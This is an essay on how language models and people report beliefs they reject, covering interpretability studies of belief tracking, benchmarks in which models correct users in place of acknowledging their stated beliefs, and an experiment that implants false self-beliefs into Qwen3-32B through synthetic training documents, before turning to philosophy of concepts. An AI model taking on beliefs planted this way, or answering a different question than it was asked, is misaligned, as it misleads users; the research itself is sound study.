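A de dicto report, such as "Kirwan believed that heated metals lose phlogiston", attributes a claim to someone without endorsing it, whereas a warning label marks a claim as false. To handle such reports well, a model has to track who believes what, even when it has learned that the believer is wrong.

### How a model looks up a character's belief

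*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests Llama 3 70B and two other models on stories like the following. Bob fills an opaque jar with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the jar contains. The instructions tell it to answer "unknown" when a character is unaware of something.

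The model processes the story before the question that determines which fact it will need. Prakash and colleagues found that it retrieves that fact using what they call a *lookback*, which works like a cloakroom ticket. An attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to a coat, gives the owner the other half, and later finds the coat by matching them. In the model, the coat corresponds to a piece of information called the *payload*. The *address* is the half stored beside the payload, and the *pointer* is the half carried forward to a later token. Attention heads compare the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens and bring forward the payload whose address matches.

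The numbers on the tickets are *ordering IDs*, which record whether a character, object or drink came first or second in the story. The model answers the question about Carla and the cup in three steps:

1. *Binding.* At the word "coffee", the model stores the IDs of Carla (second character) and the cup (second object) beside the ID of the coffee (second drink). It does the same for Bob, the jar and the beer, which all came first.
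2. *Finding the drink.* When the question names Carla and the cup, the model carries their IDs to the last token of the prompt. These match the address at "coffee", so the model retrieves the ID "second drink".
3. *Fetching the word.* The model uses "second drink" as a new pointer, looks back at "coffee" again and retrieves the word itself.

To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activations at the last token of that prompt into the same position in the original prompt. If the activations already contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If they contained only the pointer "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is the wrong answer in both stories.

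Copying the activations at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", and copying them after layer 56 changed it to "tea". The answer "beer" is strong evidence for a pointer, because the copied activations came from a story with no beer in it. The researchers tested 80 cases of this kind.

If a story also states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know that the cup contains coffee. The model seems to handle this with another lookback, whose ticket is a *visibility ID* created at the sentence about who can see whom. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from stories where one character could observe the other into stories where he could not, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the activations for the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying those for the question and answer changed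 it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they copied both, as we would expect if the two halves of the ticket have to match. The payload may be the observed character's ordering ID, but stories with two characters are not enough to determine this.

These experiments mainly concern differences between characters. The stories are invented, so nothing the model learned in training conflicts with the claim that the cup contains coffee. Carla also doesn't know what is in the jar, but she isn't mistaken about it. The model could presumably use the first two lookbacks just as well to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which is not a question about belief.

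### Belief and reality in the same text

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used text describing a false belief: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched the activations of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for small sets of directions and found two kinds, which have different functions.

Directions of the first kind, called a *value slot*, carry the colour. Copying activations along these directions from another example changes what the model says Anna thinks. Directions found in this way had 87–95% as much effect on the model's answers about the real colour. The model therefore seems to represent the colour in Anna's belief (blue) and the real colour (red) in the same format, as the test of shared content requires.

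The second kind, a *router*, acts at the end of the question and selects which colour the model reports. The researchers took the router's activations from a text about someone's belief that a different object had a third colour, and copied them into a question that the model would normally answer with "red". The answer changed to "blue", the colour Anna believed, and never to the third colour. Removing the router for belief from OLMo 2 reduced the model's accuracy about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%. Removing a separate router for reality reduced its accuracy about the real colour from 100% to 2%.

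The model uses the status difference in the routers. The colour words also carry a status difference, since a probe on one Qwen model perfectly classified whether a colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the directions that control the colour do not depend on that difference. Colours are also an easy case for shared content, because representing "blue" takes far less information than representing phlogiston.

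A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, covers beliefs and other contexts, including paintings ("In the painting, the cup is green"), films, hypothetical situations and the past. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report that directions trained to control one kind of context also control the others. The three model families scored between 0.71 and 0.89, where 1 would be complete transfer.

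This partly fits Leslie's theory, which led us to expect similar labels on stories and on belief reports. But "Yesterday, the cup was green" does not describe anyone's mental state, so the models may have a general way of keeping apart several values for one object, and use it for beliefs among other things. In both studies, "reality" is also only what the text says, since a model has no prior knowledge of the colour of an imaginary cup.

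### Beliefs that the model rejects

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that includes beliefs that conflict with what models have learned. It starts from 500 true statements and 500 false ones, made by changing details of true statements. One task presents each statement in the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" Another uses "Mary believes that *p*. Does Mary believe that *p*?" The correct answer to both is yes, whether or not *p* is true.

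The full benchmark has 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, and the researchers published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was attributed to a third person, accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs. In older models, the drops for false beliefs were 38.6% and 15.5%.

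Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. The drop was larger for DeepSeek R1, from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models as a group acknowledged 95% of false beliefs attributed to a third person but only 62.6% of those stated in the first person.

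In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, the senior researcher, describes a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains. Zou says that if this user asks ChatGPT what fraction they themselves believe people use, it explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user.

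However, the questions about Mary and about the user have the same form, and a model can answer both by repeating what it has just read. A model that did not understand belief reports should fail at both. The newer models' success with Mary suggests that they understand belief reports but tend to correct users, who, unlike the absent Mary, may want to know that they are wrong.

### Testing the habit of correcting users

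Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten models with downloadable weights, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family released in 2026. They repeated the first-person task, then added an instruction to answer about the user's belief and not to check facts. The table shows how often six of the models correctly answered yes.

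| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

The instruction removed most of the gap. It raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over all ten models and four ways of expressing a belief, such as "I think" and "I suppose". An instruction to check facts lowered accuracy to 37.2%. In one example without any added instruction, a user expressed the belief that a pope had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, and Gemma 3 12B answered that the user did not believe this. Its reasoning was that the rulers were Muslim, so the statement was false.

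Results with other wordings support the same conclusion. When users said they "seriously doubt" a claim, the models acknowledged the doubt *more* often if the claim was false. We would expect this from a model that judges whether the user is right, since doubting a false claim is correct.

The right answer on this test is always yes, so an instruction that merely made models more agreeable would also raise the scores. Nguyen and Salim did not ask questions whose right answer is no, such as whether a user who believes *p* also disbelieves it. They did try reducing models' attention to the claim while the models wrote their answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When asked whether the false claim was true, the model still correctly answered no 80% of the time, down from 83%, so it had not simply become more inclined to say yes. The other nine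 models showed little or no benefit.

The errors in KaBLE are also the opposite of a failure of contained use. The model's view of the world affects its report of what the user believes, as if a historian denied that Kirwan believed in phlogiston because phlogiston does not exist. The 83% figure is more direct evidence about contained use. It suggests that Llama 3.1 8B usually rejects a false claim even when the user has just said they believe it.

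Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude. A forum post, *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports results for some of these models on FANToM, a benchmark about who knows what in a group conversation. FANToM's strict score counts a scenario only if the model answers every question about the participants' beliefs correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5 for people. The human score comes from the original study, but the new scores come from a sample of 174 scenarios graded differently, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and people is approximate.

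In one scenario, a man describes volunteering in Ecuador before another participant, Nathaniel, arrives. Claude Opus 4.8 had read the whole conversation and wrongly assumed that Nathaniel also knew about the volunteering. Such errors are consistent with earlier research. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises that research as showing that models are somewhat sensitive to characters' beliefs, but that small changes to the stories disrupt this sensitivity.

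### What a speaker's words imply about belief

People often reveal their beliefs by asserting things, without saying "I believe", so it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out this puzzle, now called Moore's paradox. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud, because reading a sentence aloud does not imply believing it.

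In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on sentences in which a speaker states something and then denies believing it. In one version, Robin sincerely says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In another, a teacher has asked her to read the first half from a worksheet and add a comment. When the models reasoned before answering, they accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often in the classroom version, but accepted an ordinary sentence only 6 points more often. The models therefore distinguish asserting a claim from merely voicing it, as they would need to do with a historian who reads Scheele's notes to a class.

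But the models do not seem to reach these judgments by working out what Robin believes. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what a speaker in a given state of mind could say, and separately what state of mind a speaker of the paradoxical sentence could be in. The two sets of answers did not match. For example, the models answered that someone who has evidence that the gate is closed, but does not believe it, would say only that it is open. Yet they also answered that such a person could say the paradoxical sentence. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, so they may have been applying a rule learned from text about the paradox.

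### A false belief attributed to the model itself

It would be just as absurd for someone to say, "This enzyme needs lipoic acid, but I believe that it doesn't." Another person could report the same mistake without absurdity. A forum post, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, describes an experiment that used SDF to teach Qwen3-32B reports of this kind about itself, in the form "Qwen3 believes *X*, even though *X* is false." In one case, *X* was that the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase works without lipoic acid.

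The claim about Qwen3 is a de dicto report, and the documents explicitly state that the reported belief is wrong. If the model treats the claim only as a report, it should say that Qwen3 makes this mistake but answer questions about the enzyme correctly, whichever name it is given. If it predicts what Qwen3 would say, it should repeat the mistake when answering as Qwen3 but not when answering as another assistant. If training makes the false claim more likely in any text about the enzyme, the model should repeat the mistake under every name.

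The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 documents, none of which showed Qwen3 answering a question with the false claim. They then asked the model eight questions about Qwen3's supposed mistake and eight about the enzyme. They used either no system prompt or one that told the model it was Qwen3, told it that it was Claude, or asked it to play Qwen3.

Under every prompt, the model said that Qwen3 makes the mistake. When asked about the enzyme itself, it gave the false answer more often if the prompt called the model Qwen3, and most often if the prompt asked it to play Qwen3. In one answer, which the researchers selected as an extreme example, it wrote as Qwen3 that recent research had found an alternative to lipoic acid. As Claude, it called lipoic acid crucial. The model could therefore still give the correct chemistry after training, but as Qwen3 it sometimes asserted the false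 claim instead of only attributing it to Qwen3.

Most of the other harmless claims gave similar results. An exception was the popular myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which the model repeated just as often when it was called Claude. It rarely adopted a false claim about haemoglobin under any name.

The model adopted harmful claims much less often, such as the claim that nickel carbonyl, a highly toxic compound, forms only under industrial conditions. It can form at room temperature. The researchers suggest that the model behaves less like a neutral predictor and more like an actor who has values and resists lines that could hurt someone. A reader of the post proposed the simpler explanation that training against false or dangerous statements suppresses them regardless of what the model predicts Qwen3 would say.

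When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 had the false belief but did not adopt the belief under any name. However, the prompts contained at most 30,000 tokens of documents, while the training set contained about 20 million. The researchers also point out that it is odd for a user to send a chatbot many documents about its own errors and then ask about the same subject.

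The false answers after training may be a form of role-play. A model could take "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave like the Qwen3 in the documents, and the researchers consider this very plausible. It would explain why the model, though still Qwen3, gave fewer false answers without a system prompt. But companies often name the assistant in the system prompt, and if someone asks such an assistant about an enzyme, a false answer is a failure of contained use, whatever caused it.

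The researchers also tried attributing ignorance, instead of error, to the model. They trained it on events from 2025 and on the statement that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. If the model were predicting how an ignorant Qwen3 would respond, it would decline to answer questions about those events. It declined 5% of the time when they called it Qwen3 in the prompt and 2% when they called it Claude. Even when they asked it to play Qwen3, it declined only 17% of the time, and otherwise used knowledge Qwen3 was not supposed to have.

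## Whether understanding a claim requires accepting it

To report accurately that Kirwan believed in phlogiston, a historian has to understand what he believed. If understanding a claim required accepting it, she could not do this while rejecting his theory, and separation would be impossible for people as well as for language models. Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that understanding does require acceptance of some kind. Their arguments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

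- *This belief:* to understand a claim, someone has to accept that claim.
- *Most beliefs:* to understand a speaker, someone has to agree with most of what the speaker believes.
- *Some beliefs:* to understand a speaker, someone has to share at least some of the speaker's beliefs.

If understanding a concept required believing that it refers, the two could not be separated. Requiring only broad agreement with the people who use the concept would allow them to be separated, because a historian could agree with Kirwan about almost everything, from the colour of rust to the weight of lead, and still deny that phlogiston exists.

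### Agreement as a condition of interpretation

Suppose you and a friend are watching a ketch, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the arrangement is slightly different. Your friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that if your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more likely that your friend uses the word differently.

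Whether someone holds a sentence true depends both on what they mean by it and on what they believe. An interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker holds true can't work out the meanings without knowing the beliefs, or the beliefs without knowing the meanings. Davidson thinks the only way to start interpreting an unknown language is to assume that its speakers are mostly right, as far as the interpreter can judge. If they accept a certain sentence only when it is raining, for example, the interpreter can translate it as "It is raining".

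Davidson argues that to understand other people, an interpreter has to "count them right in most matters", which philosophers call the principle of *charity*. Until she has matched most of a speaker's sentences with her own, she cannot identify any of them as mistakes.

Scheele's chemistry fits this account well. Readers can tell that his "dephlogisticated muriatic acid" was chlorine because he was right about so much else, such as how he made the gas and what colour it was. If they thought he was wrong about all of that too, they would have no reason to think he was writing about chlorine.

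Davidson's argument supports the claim about most beliefs, but it leaves room for disagreement about any particular one. He says charity is meant to make disagreement meaningful, and he allows interpreters to attribute errors they can explain. Belief in phlogiston is such an error, because a flame looks like something escaping from the wood, and the ash weighs less than the wood did.

Allowing for errors that can be explained also makes it less clear that understanding someone requires agreeing with them about *most* things. If your friend had been looking into the sun, it would be more reasonable to conclude that they had misidentified the boat. Someone deceived since childhood might have a great many false beliefs, and an interpreter who knew about the deception could make sense of them all. She would still need to share some of this person's beliefs, such as those about what the deceivers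 had said, but perhaps not most of them.

Davidson also thinks nothing can force us to say whether people who think differently from us have different beliefs or different concepts. He remarks that Kuhn, who denied that modern language can translate older theories, was brilliant at describing them in modern language. The two disagree about translation, but on either view a historian can understand phlogiston theory without believing it.

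### Concepts as habits of inference

*Inferential-role theories* provide a more direct argument that understanding a claim can require accepting it. On these theories, having a concept consists at least partly in being disposed to draw certain inferences with it. This is plausible for the concept *if*. Suppose someone accepts both that today is the 20th and that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall, but sees no reason to think that she is playing. This might suggest that they don't understand "if". The inference they fail to draw, from "if *p*, then *q*" and *p* to *q*, is called *modus ponens*.

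The concept of phlogiston might work in the same way, with inferences such as these:

- *x* can burn, so *x* contains phlogiston.
- *x* contains phlogiston, so *x* gives off phlogiston when it burns.

A modern chemist who sees wood burn does not infer that it contains phlogiston. If having the concept of phlogiston required drawing that inference, she would lack the concept, and so could not understand Kirwan's defence of phlogiston or disagree with it.

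Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, rejects this approach, which he says dominated English-language philosophy for decades. On his view, having the concept of phlogiston means being able to think about phlogiston as such. That would avoid the problem, but another solution keeps the connection between concepts and inferences.

### Gilbert's experiments on belief

Some psychologists have argued that understanding a sentence involves accepting it. Descartes thought people first understand an idea and then decide whether to believe it, whereas Spinoza thought they believe it in the course of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the mind as Spinoza saw it to a library that labels only its fiction, where a new novel looks like nonfiction until a librarian has read and labelled it.

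If Spinoza was right, interrupting people just after they read a statement should make them mistake false statements for true ones, but not the reverse. Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they would learn words of the Hopi language. The words were actually invented, so the students could not rely on what they already knew. A computer showed them sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" and followed most of them with the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded less than a second after that word, and the students had to press a button as fast as possible. Later they had to say which sentences had been true.

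In another experiment, 20 students watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was happy or pretending to be. Sometimes they learned this before they saw the face. The table shows how often students gave the right answer in the two experiments.

| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences | 55% | 35% |
| Sincere smiles | 60% | 65% |
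| Insincere smiles | 65% | 35% |

Interruption mainly harmed students' memory for what was false. It made no difference whether they learned that a smile was insincere before or after seeing it, so a warning did not protect them. When they misjudged a sentence they had never seen, they called it false more often than true, so the errors did not come from a tendency to answer "true" when unsure.

A third experiment involved no interruption. Thirty students memorised facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then judged whether sentences about it were true, including some they had just speed-read without judging. Speed-reading raised their accuracy on true sentences from 91.6% to 95.9%, but lowered it on false ones from 83.1% to 75.5%. Gilbert and colleagues infer that merely reading a sentence left a trace of it in memory as true. However, a sentence that people have just read also feels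 familiar, and a tendency to judge familiar sentences true would produce the same pattern.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested whether false information would also affect decisions. Participants read reports about a criminal defendant that contained statements marked as false, and then recommended a prison sentence. Some did a distracting task as they read, and they recommended much longer sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse than when they made it sound milder. In a further experiment, participants read about a student, some of them under time pressure, and rated how much they liked the student. Both distraction and time pressure led people to believe the false information and use it in their judgments.

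### A reply to Gilbert

Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) replied in *Believe It or Not: On the Possibility of Suspending Belief*. They pointed out that learning a sentence is false sometimes tells people little. If a twyrin is not a doctor, it could be almost anything else, so there is nothing definite to remember. But someone who learns that a light is not on can remember that it is off. In their first experiment, interruption made people forget that a statement was false only when its falsehood was uninformative. If people always accepted a statement first, interruption should have had the same effect on both kinds of statement.

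In their second experiment, participants read a statement and then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised words that the statement implied faster when they had been told it was true than when they had been told it was false or told neither. On Spinoza's view, an unlabelled statement should have the same effect as one labelled true, because the reader has accepted it and has no reason to reject it.

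This explanation works less well for the smiling faces, because an insincere smile was informative. It meant that the man had been made sad. But the students saw the same smiles again during the test, so if they had forgotten whether a man was sincere, his smile was a reason to guess that he was happy.

Even if Gilbert's hypothesis is correct, it implies only that people accept a claim briefly. On his account, people who have time to think can then reject the claim and still understand it. Each time a historian reads that metals lose phlogiston, she might accept it for a fraction of a second. That would make mistakes more likely when she was tired or distracted, but it would not prevent her from understanding the theory and rejecting it.

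### The Ramsey and Carnap sentences for phlogiston

If a concept depends on inferences, someone can have it without believing that it refers, as long as the inferences are conditional. A method associated with the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap shows how by dividing a theory into one sentence about what exists and another about how to use a word.

Let *T(x)* stand for this description of a role:

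*x is in everything that can burn, x leaves things when they burn, and x leaves metals when they are heated to a powder.*

The phlogiston theory is then *T(phlogiston)*, which attributes this role to phlogiston. We can divide it into two parts:

- *Ramsey sentence: ∃x T(x).* Something plays this role.
- *Carnap sentence: ∃x T(x) → T(phlogiston).* If anything plays this role, phlogiston does.

Together, the two sentences are equivalent to the original theory. If something plays the role, and phlogiston plays it if anything does, then phlogiston plays it. Conversely, if phlogiston plays the role, then something does, which is the Ramsey sentence. The Carnap sentence also follows, because in elementary logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its second half is true.

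Only the Ramsey sentence implies that a substance with phlogiston's properties exists. Kirwan accepted both sentences while he believed the theory. A historian rejects the Ramsey sentence but accepts the Carnap sentence, which tells her what would count as phlogiston. Someone who had independently thought of such a substance but had never heard the word "phlogiston" would accept only the Ramsey sentence.

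Accepting the Carnap sentence has to mean more than thinking it true. In elementary logic, an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Since nothing plays the role, "If anything plays this role, the Moon does" is also true, but we learn nothing about the Moon from it. The difference lies in how the historian would reason if new experiments convinced her that something does leave burning wood and heated metals in this way. She would conclude that phlogiston exists, not that the Moon plays the role.

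Standard logic assumes that every name refers, so using "phlogiston" as a name would bring back the commitment to its existence. Philosophers can avoid this by using a logic that allows empty names, or by replacing the name with a description such as "is phlogiston", which may apply to nothing.

Deciding what belongs in *T(x)* is harder. Cavendish at one time identified phlogiston with inflammable air, and Scheele thought manganese attracted phlogiston. If the role included everything each chemist believed about phlogiston, each would have a different Carnap sentence and so a different concept, and they could not have disagreed about the same supposed substance. The role must therefore be a core they shared, but there may be no exact answer about what that core was.

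### Conditional acceptance

Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning* (2003) is a debate about whether having a concept requires drawing particular inferences. Boghossian tries to explain why people are entitled to reason by modus ponens, even though any argument for it would probably have to use it. His initial idea is that nobody can be blamed for making an inference that is required for having the concept *if*.

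But the same idea would justify bad inferences. Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", whose rules allow someone to infer "*A* tonk *B*" from any sentence *A*, and then to infer *B* from "*A* tonk *B*". Anyone who followed these rules could infer any sentence from any other. Michael Dummett's example is "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. Its rules allow someone to infer "*x* is Boche" from "*x* is German", and then "*x* is cruel" from "*x* is Boche", but learning a word cannot entitle anyone to believe that Germans are cruel.

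Boghossian (2003), in *Epistemic Analyticity*, responds by distinguishing two versions of a concept. Having the ordinary concept of a neutrino, a kind of subatomic particle, requires accepting only the Carnap sentence for neutrino theory, while having the concept he calls *neutrino+* requires accepting the whole theory. He regards neutrino+ as a real concept but a defective one, because people who have it can't reasonably ask whether neutrinos exist. In his view, a concept should not be open only to "those who believe a certain creed".

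Eighteenth-century chemists may have had either the concept *phlogiston* or a defective concept, *phlogiston+*, which a person can have only by accepting the theory. If they had *phlogiston+*, a modern historian could not share it. Kirwan's change of mind suggests that they had the ordinary concept. If he had had *phlogiston+*, he would have lost it when he gave up the theory and could no longer have used it to say what he had been wrong about. It is much more natural to say that he came to reject something he still understood.

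Boghossian does not think every concept can be conditional. The Carnap sentence uses "if" and "there is", so nobody could accept it without already having some logical concepts. He concludes that people have to accept the basic inferences for these concepts outright, including modus ponens. His argument therefore supports a version of the claim about some beliefs, in which everyone who understands "if" has to accept certain inferences.

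Timothy Williamson objects that a thinker could follow a rule instead of using "if" in the Carnap sentence. For phlogiston, the rule would be to infer *T(phlogiston)* directly from any claim that a particular thing *A* plays the role. Boghossian replies that someone who followed this rule would only be relabelling a concept they already had, not making their use of the word depend on whether something plays the role. That, he says, would require the concepts *if* and *there is*.

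### Speakers who reject the inference

Williamson also objects more generally that competent speakers can reject any inference that supposedly gives a word its meaning. He gives himself and Boghossian as examples. Both know what racists mean by "Boche", and they find the word offensive because they understand it, but neither would infer that someone is cruel from the fact that he is German. People can have a concept by understanding a word for it, even if they reject the inferences that other speakers draw.

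The objection extends to logic. The logician Vann McGee argued in 1985 that modus ponens has exceptions. Before the US presidential election of 1980, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Someone who had seen the polls had good reason to believe both of these:

- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
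- A Republican will win.

By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But the polls suggested that if Reagan didn't win, Carter would. Many philosophers think that McGee was wrong about what the example shows, but it would be absurd to say that he doesn't understand the word "if".

McGee's case counts against the idea that understanding "if" requires accepting every use of modus ponens. It doesn't show that someone who understands "if" could reject modus ponens altogether, since McGee objected only to cases where one "if" sentence contains another. Rattan and Wikforss, in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, reply that Williamson's arguments defeat only the strictest version of the view he attacks, that people understand something if and only if they accept a particular truth. On a looser version, a speaker could reject any one of the usual inferences but not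 nearly all of them. If someone never drew any of the usual conclusions from "if" sentences, we would have no reason to think they meant *if*.

The claim that understanding a word requires accepting some beliefs can mean two things. The stronger version is that everyone who understands the word has to accept the same particular beliefs or inferences, which Williamson's examples make doubtful. The weaker version is that everyone who understands it has to accept some of the usual ones, though different people may accept different ones. Williamson's examples don't rule out the weaker version, and it is all that Davidson's argument clearly requires once we allow for explicable error.

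### Keeping track of two sets of commitments

A listener who rejects a claim still has to work out what would follow from it. Robert Brandom explains how she can do this in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, someone who asserts something *undertakes* a commitment, which includes accepting what follows from it and defending it if challenged. A listener *attributes* this commitment to the speaker and decides separately whether to undertake it herself. She keeps score of each person's commitments, including her own, and updates the score as the conversation goes on.

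Suppose a phlogiston theorist tells a modern chemist that a piece of iron has rusted. He then heats the rust with charcoal and gets iron back. She can keep score as follows:

| Event | Commitment she attributes to him | Commitment she undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| The iron rusts | The iron has lost phlogiston | The iron has taken up oxygen |
| Charcoal turns the rust back into iron | The charcoal has supplied phlogiston | The charcoal has removed oxygen |

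Suppose a chemist who believes in phlogiston wants to turn rust into iron. A modern chemist can predict that he will look for a substance rich in phlogiston, though she would look for one that takes up oxygen. To make this prediction, she has to know which inferences he would draw, but she doesn't have to draw them herself.

McCullagh, in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, uses a similar distinction to reconcile Williamson's argument with inferential-role theories. He distinguishes using a concept directly, as in "Klaus is a Boche", from using it to report what someone thinks, as in "John thinks that Klaus is a Boche". Perhaps only people who accept the racist inferences can use the concept directly. Others can still report John's thought if they accept inferences about believers, such as this one:

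*John believes that Klaus is a Boche, so John believes that Klaus is cruel.*

Williamson and Boghossian can both accept this inference, because its conclusion is about John, not Klaus. If McCullagh is right, understanding a claim can require knowing what its believers would infer, which is different from inferring it oneself.

Brandom points out that people who reject the inferences behind "Boche" can't say that there are no Boche, because by the usual rules this would mean that there are no Germans. By contrast, a historian who has the conditional concept of phlogiston can say that there is no phlogiston, so she can use the concept directly to deny the theory as well as to report it.

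McCullagh also finds a problem with Brandom's account of reports. According to Brandom, "Galileo said that the earth moves" means roughly that Galileo committed himself to what the reporter would be committed to if she said "the earth moves". But a reporter who rejects a concept may be unable to use it in her own assertions. McCullagh suggests that the account could instead refer to what she would be committed to if she did not reject the concept. With this change, reporting a belief involves something like supposing it, as the chemistry teacher does, while keeping track of whose belief it is.

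### Evidence from language models

Language models provide some evidence that understanding a claim does not require accepting it. Sutradhar and Roger found that an unmodified Qwen3-8B distinguished false claims in its prompt from true ones, which it could hardly have done without representing their content.

This does not rule out Gilbert's hypothesis, since the model might have represented each claim as true in earlier layers and corrected it in later ones. Researchers could test this by applying a truth probe at every layer as a model reads false statements about familiar subjects. They could then interfere with the later layers, as Gilbert's tone interfered with his students. If the hypothesis holds for models, the interference should make false statements look true without making true statements look false.

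Falsity labels failed in training much as warnings failed in Gilbert's experiment with smiling faces. But Slocum and colleagues' models could recognise the same documents as false in a prompt, so the belief came from training on the documents rather than from understanding them.

None of these experiments tests Davidson's claim that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, because even a model with an implanted falsehood agrees with people about nearly everything else. A better test would be to train a model from scratch on text in which most ordinary statements were false, then ask people to interpret what it wrote. Davidson's argument predicts that they would decide its words had different meanings rather than conclude that it was wrong about almost everything.

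## Understanding human values without sharing them

A historian who rejects the phlogiston theory can say that there is no phlogiston. A historian of Victorian marriage can't dismiss chastity in the same way, because many Victorians were chaste. She might accept that chastity existed, and even agree with a clergyman of the time about exactly which of his parishioners were chaste, but still see nothing admirable in chastity.

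It is less obvious that she can fully understand the clergyman while withholding approval. Some philosophers think people can't learn to use an evaluative concept without taking some interest in why its users care about it.

### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

To call someone cruel is to say that they willingly make others suffer, and to condemn them for it. Calling someone chaste describes their sexual conduct and usually praises it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams called such concepts *thick*. Whether they apply depends on the facts, so someone who mistakes caution for cowardice has made an error. They also guide action, since the cruelty of a plan is a reason not to carry it out. *Thin* concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate things without describing them in much detail.

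On the simplest account, a thick concept is a neutral description with an attitude attached. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* discusses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a people called the Kumi, who have the concept "gopa". When the Kumi see someone kill an outsider in the face of danger, they conclude that the act is gopa, and then that they should glory in it. If the description and the attitude are as separate as this example suggests, a visitor could learn which killings are gopa without glorying in them.

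John McDowell argued in 1981 that evaluative concepts do not work like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out his argument roughly as follows:

1. If we could split an evaluative concept into an attitude and a neutral description that covers the same cases, an outsider could learn which cases it covers without understanding why its users value or condemn them.
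2. An outsider could not do this, because she would not know how to apply the concept to new cases.
3. Therefore, we cannot split the concept in this way.

Croom defends the second step with the example of courage. Suppose an outsider thinks that courage is strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps every crying baby in a hospital so that he can read in quiet fits this description, but nobody would call him courageous. The outsider could add that the determination must serve a worthwhile end, but then she would be using an evaluation to decide what counts as courage.

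This example shows only that one short description fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a neutral pattern might cover the right cases even if it formed no part of the word's meaning, much as H₂O turned out to be what people had been calling water. An outsider might then pick up the pattern without being able to state it. Stephan Burton's proposal keeps description and attitude separate while accepting that outsiders would struggle. He suggested that a thick concept means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of" a description. "Selfish" would then cover only the bad ways of putting oneself first, and someone who knew only the description would not know which those were.

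Language models learn patterns that nobody has put into words, but they are not a fair test of McDowell's second step because they are not the kind of outsiders he had in mind. The text they learn from contains praise, blame, excuses and arguments about what counts as cruel, as well as neutral descriptions of cruel acts. A model that applies "cruel" correctly to a new case may be relying on what it has learned about people's disapproval. A fairer test would teach one copy of a model an invented thick word from neutral descriptions of the cases the word covers, and teach a second copy the same cases along with the reasons the word's users have for admiring them. If McDowell is right, only the second copy would do well on unfamiliar cases.

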